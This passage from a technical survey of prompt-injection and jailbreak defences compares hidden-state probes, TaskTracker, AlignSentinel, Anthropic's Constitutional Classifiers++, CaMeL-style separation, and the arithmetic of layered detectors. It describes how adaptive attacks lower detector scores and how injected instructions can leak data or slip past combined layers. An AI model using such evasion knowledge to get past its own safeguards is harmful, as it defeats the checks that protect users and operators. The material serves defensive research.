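A probe on the protected model also avoids the mismatch between the model's tokeniser and a separate detector's. If an invisible character breaks a word into rare fragments, the probe and the model work from the same fragments. If the model recovers the word from context, its hidden states may encode the meaning, which the probe can then use. If the model cannot recover the word, the probe may miss the attack, but the attack will probably fail.

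A probe's weights still come from labelled examples, so it can learn shortcuts like any other classifier. Fomin's probes lost much of their accuracy on unseen datasets. Attackers can also change the hidden states that a probe reads. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a probe on the middle layer of Vicuna-7B, an old open model. It separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93, but it blocked only 30 of 800 prompts that an automated search had produced.

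Probes also have practical limits. The operator needs access to the model's internals, which most hosted services do not offer. The model has to process the text before the probe can score it, so the operator blocks the answer or tool call instead of the input. A probe fits one model, so a new version may need a new probe.

### TaskTracker: comparing the state before and after

A single hidden state mixes the user's request with the document that the model has read. *TaskTracker*, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) describe in *Get my drift?*, tries to isolate the document's effect. It records the last token's hidden state twice, once after the model has read only the request and once after it has read the request and the document, and subtracts:

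Δ = h(request and document) − h(request)

A logistic probe then classifies Δ. A document that contains only information should leave the model's task unchanged, but an instruction in the document may change it. Abdelnabi and colleagues call this change task drift.

The probes were trained on encyclopedia paragraphs with ordinary questions and tasks inserted. Jailbreaks and malicious instructions were deliberately left out of the training data but included in the test set. The best probes had an AUC of at least 0.99 on each of six language models. The table compares a probe on Phi-3 14B with two text classifiers, on this test set and on a private one of about 13,000 texts with longer documents, more languages and subtler injections.

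| Detector | AUC, main test | AUC, private test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.974 | 0.728 |
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | 0.988 | 0.959 |
| TaskTracker | 0.996 | 0.934 |
| TaskTracker, retrained on similar data | – | 0.989 |

TaskTracker performed far better on the unfamiliar texts than Prompt Guard. It still trailed Prompt Shields, which Microsoft had trained on similar data, until the researchers retrained TaskTracker on such data. Comparing internal states therefore reduces a detector's dependence on training data but does not eliminate it. These AUCs also do not measure recall at a low false-positive rate.

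Another test checked whether the probe detects instructions or just questions. The injected texts contained an instruction to answer a question, while the clean texts contained the same question in ordinary prose. A probe on an early layer of Phi-3 3.8B had an AUC of only 0.577, but one on a later layer reached 0.997. The later layers evidently encode the difference between an instruction to answer a question and a mention of it.

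TaskTracker treats every instruction in a document as a fault, even a harmless one, because Abdelnabi and colleagues hold that a model should never execute data. As a result, some ordinary documents look suspicious. The researchers asked Mixtral, another open model, to summarise 1,000 harmless chatbot conversations, which are full of instructions, and used a trained network to measure the distance between the two states. The distance averaged 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for injected ones. It fell to 0.54 when the prompt firmly told the model to ignore instructions in the conversation. The number of false alarms may depend on how the developer words the prompt.

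The researchers also tried two simple ways of disguising the injected task, and neither worked. They did not consider these results conclusive and entered TaskTracker in the LLMail contest.

### AlignSentinel: does the instruction fit the task?

Many tool outputs contain instructions that an assistant should follow. For example, a grammar checker may tell a writing assistant to "use active voice". *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three classes: text whose instruction conflicts with the task, text whose instruction fits the task, and text without an instruction.

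Their classifier works on attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. A model computes these weights in many parallel units, called heads, in every layer. For token i of the tool output and token j of the user's request, AlignSentinel collects the weights from all heads and layers into a vector zᵢⱼ. The simpler version averages the vectors over all pairs of tokens and classifies the average:

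z̄ = (1 / (m·n)) Σ zᵢⱼ

Here m and n are the numbers of tokens in the two texts. The other version passes each vector through a small network before averaging, which preserves more detail and usually works better. For direct injections, the developer's instructions take the place of the user's request.

GPT-4o generated the benchmark, which covers 80 simulated agents in eight fields. Jia and colleagues trained on eight agents in each field and tested on the other two. The table shows the range of results across the eight fields, with Qwen3-8B as the language model.

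| Detector | Direct, missed | Direct, false alarms | Indirect, missed | Indirect, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignSentinel, better version | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| TaskTracker's method | 9–40% | 4–33% | 10–39% | 1–37% |
| DataSentinel | 31–73% | 18–66% | 0–31% | 0–48% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 95–100% | 0–1% | 70–100% | 0% |
| DeBERTa, text only | 0–72% | 0–25% | 0–17% | 0–3% |

A summary table in the same paper gives slightly higher averages for AlignSentinel, with 2% of indirect attacks missed. DataSentinel's false alarms match its developers' warning that it may flag legitimate instructions. TaskTracker's method does much worse here than in its own paper, even though Jia and colleagues trained it on the same data as AlignSentinel. This is partly because they used it to tell good instructions from bad ones, which it was not designed to do.

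The DeBERTa result in the last row is a reason for some caution about the benchmark. The classifier received only the tool output, not the user's request, so it could not check whether an instruction fitted the task. Trained on the same data, it still caught every indirect attack in five of the eight fields. Many of the generated injections must therefore be recognisable from their wording alone, which may explain part of AlignSentinel's success.

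On IHEval, a benchmark from other researchers, the better version made almost no errors on tool outputs but missed 4% to 10% of conflicting user instructions, depending on the language model. In a short adaptive evaluation by Jia and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 0% to between 5% and 8%, while the share of attacks that worked on the undefended models fell from 41–49% to 17–20%. The changes that lowered the detector's score also weakened many of the attacks. A longer search might find changes that lower the score without weakening the attacks.

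### Constitutional Classifiers++: a probe in front of a larger classifier

The best-documented probe in a production-scale system is Anthropic's, which detects jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It does not address prompt injection. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on examples generated using written rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this system added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

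It also missed some answers that look harmful only next to the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which examines the prompt first and then the growing answer together with the prompt. To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it, and in the final system they replaced that first stage with a probe:

1. The probe reads the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout every exchange, while the model is writing.
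2. If its score passes a low threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two raw outputs, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

A probe that scores an unfinished answer is awkward to train, because each label covers a whole exchange and most harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to raise its score on innocent openings. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's output z (the sum w·h + b) over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot set off an alarm. They then weight the loss at position t by

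weight(t) = e^(z̄(t)) / Σ e^(z̄)

where z̄ is the averaged output and the sum runs over all positions. If three positions have averages of −2, 0 and 2, their weights are about 2%, 12% and 87%. In a harmful exchange, training concentrates on the part that already looks harmful. In a harmless one, it concentrates on the worst false alarm. On recorded jailbreaks, the probe did best with both changes.

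Hired testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions with a single jailbreak method. The paper counts a method as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk weaknesses found | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
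| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 28% | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic in December 2025, which is better evidence than a benchmark. This rate includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate can hardly be above 0.05%. However, the final system refused more than the two before it, and the often-quoted improvement from 0.38% compares it with the original 2025 deployment.

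The robustness result is less certain. The testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found no method that worked on all eight questions. But one high-risk weakness in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, higher than the measured rate of any system in the table. According to a footnote, the paid testers also found no method that worked on every question against the third system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. All of these figures come from the developers.

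### Designs that expect some attacks to pass

An assistant that summarises email does not need permission to send it. If its developer withholds that permission, an injected instruction to forward the inbox cannot succeed, however it is worded and even if the detector misses it. But the user can then no longer ask the assistant to send replies.

Permissions that cover a whole tool are often too coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email, where an injection can still leak private data in a plausible-looking message. A finer rule has to consider where the data in each message came from, which an ordinary language model does not track.

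*StruQ* (2024), an early attempt to separate instructions from data, borrowed an idea from databases. Programs used to insert a user's input directly into a database command, so the input could change the command. Prepared statements fixed this by sending the two separately. *StruQ* gives the language model a trusted prompt and untrusted data as separate inputs and trains it to handle them differently. Because the separation depends on training, the model tends to maintain it but is not guaranteed to.

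CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) enforces the separation outside the model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a sales report to the address in Ana's latest email.

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan: find the email, extract the address, send the report.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
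3. An interpreter, an ordinary program that executes the plan, records that the address came from an email and the report from a private folder.
4. Before the report leaves, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that private files may go only to known contacts.

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads the email. The instruction might still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and whether the attack then succeeds depends on the policy. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

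The drawbacks depend on the task. Someone has to write policies that are strict enough to stop leaks but still let people do their jobs. A request such as "do whatever is on the to-do list in this file" is a poor fit because the plan depends on text that the planning model must not read. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also notes that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where data will flow.

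User confirmation is the simplest of these limits to add. The agent shows the recipient and contents before it sends a message, or the amount before it pays a bill, and waits for approval. This can stop irreversible actions if the user notices something wrong. Frequent requests are likely to make people approve without reading, so it makes sense to save them for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients.

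| Design | Harm it limits | Harm that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tool permissions | Any action that needs a missing tool | Misuse of the permitted tools, false answers | The agent can do fewer tasks |
| Separation as in CaMeL | New actions, forbidden data flows | False answers, flows that the policy allows | Policy writing, fixed plans |
| User confirmation | Irreversible actions that the user recognises as wrong | Anything the user approves by mistake | Interruptions |

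### What a second layer adds

Operators often combine several of these defences and expect the chance that all of them miss an attack to be the product of their miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the assumption behind this, which is that the layers fail independently. Under that assumption, two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds no protection and the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

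For two detectors that score the same texts, with miss rates p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 10%, this simplifies to 1% + ρ × 9%.

| Correlation ρ | Attacks missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different detectors missed the same attacks, using 560 agent actions that a safety check should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 text patterns missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

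Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(share missed by all) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. By this formula, the two judges are worth about 1.3 layers, and the patterns and the judge about 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues found something similar. Their probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more jailbreaks.

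Detectors with nothing in common in their design can still miss the same attacks, because some attacks are hard for all of them. Suppose two detectors catch every attack in the easiest 80% and each misses half of the rest, so each misses 10% overall. If their errors on the hard attacks are independent, both miss a quarter of those, or 5% of all attacks, compared with 1% if their errors were independent across all attacks. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' overlap to shared difficulty, depending on how difficulty and misses are defined. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a much older example from software engineering, in which Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

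A detector's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what it will add. Yang added rules for cloud services to the text patterns, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when referrals to a human counted as misses. But the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through. Five of Yang's conclusions also reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch. The right way to count referrals depends on how well the human reviewer decides, and Yang has no data on that.

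None of Yang's actions came from an attacker who adapted to the checks. Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks on seven defences around Vicuna-7B. They attacked each defence separately, counted the harmful requests that got past every one, and then attacked the assembled system. Without the strongest defence, a guard model, the predicted success rate from the separate tests was 47%, but the actual rate was 57%. With the guard model included, 2% of requests succeeded, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. The target is old and weakly protected, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The direction of the error is more informative, because the separate tests underestimated the success rate in every comparison large enough to show a difference.

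False alarms accumulate as well. If any layer can block a text, two detectors with false-positive rates of 1% will together block between 1% and 2% of harmless texts. A fair test should compare the pair with a single detector whose threshold gives the same combined false-positive rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defences on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. When the defences were measured separately, at least one of them refused 60 of the prompts. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no single defence had refused.

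When stages run in sequence, as in Constitutional Classifiers++, the second examines only what the first sends on, so an attack gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 10% of the rest, the system misses 11.8%. This arrangement reduces computation and false alarms, but it protects well only if the first stage's threshold is low enough to send on nearly every attack.

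Tool permissions seem likely to fail independently of a detector, because rewording an attack to lower the detector's score does not change the permissions. But both can still fail on the same attack. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed most of Biswas's harmless-sounding hijacks, and permissions do not stop those either, since producing a misleading summary requires no tool.
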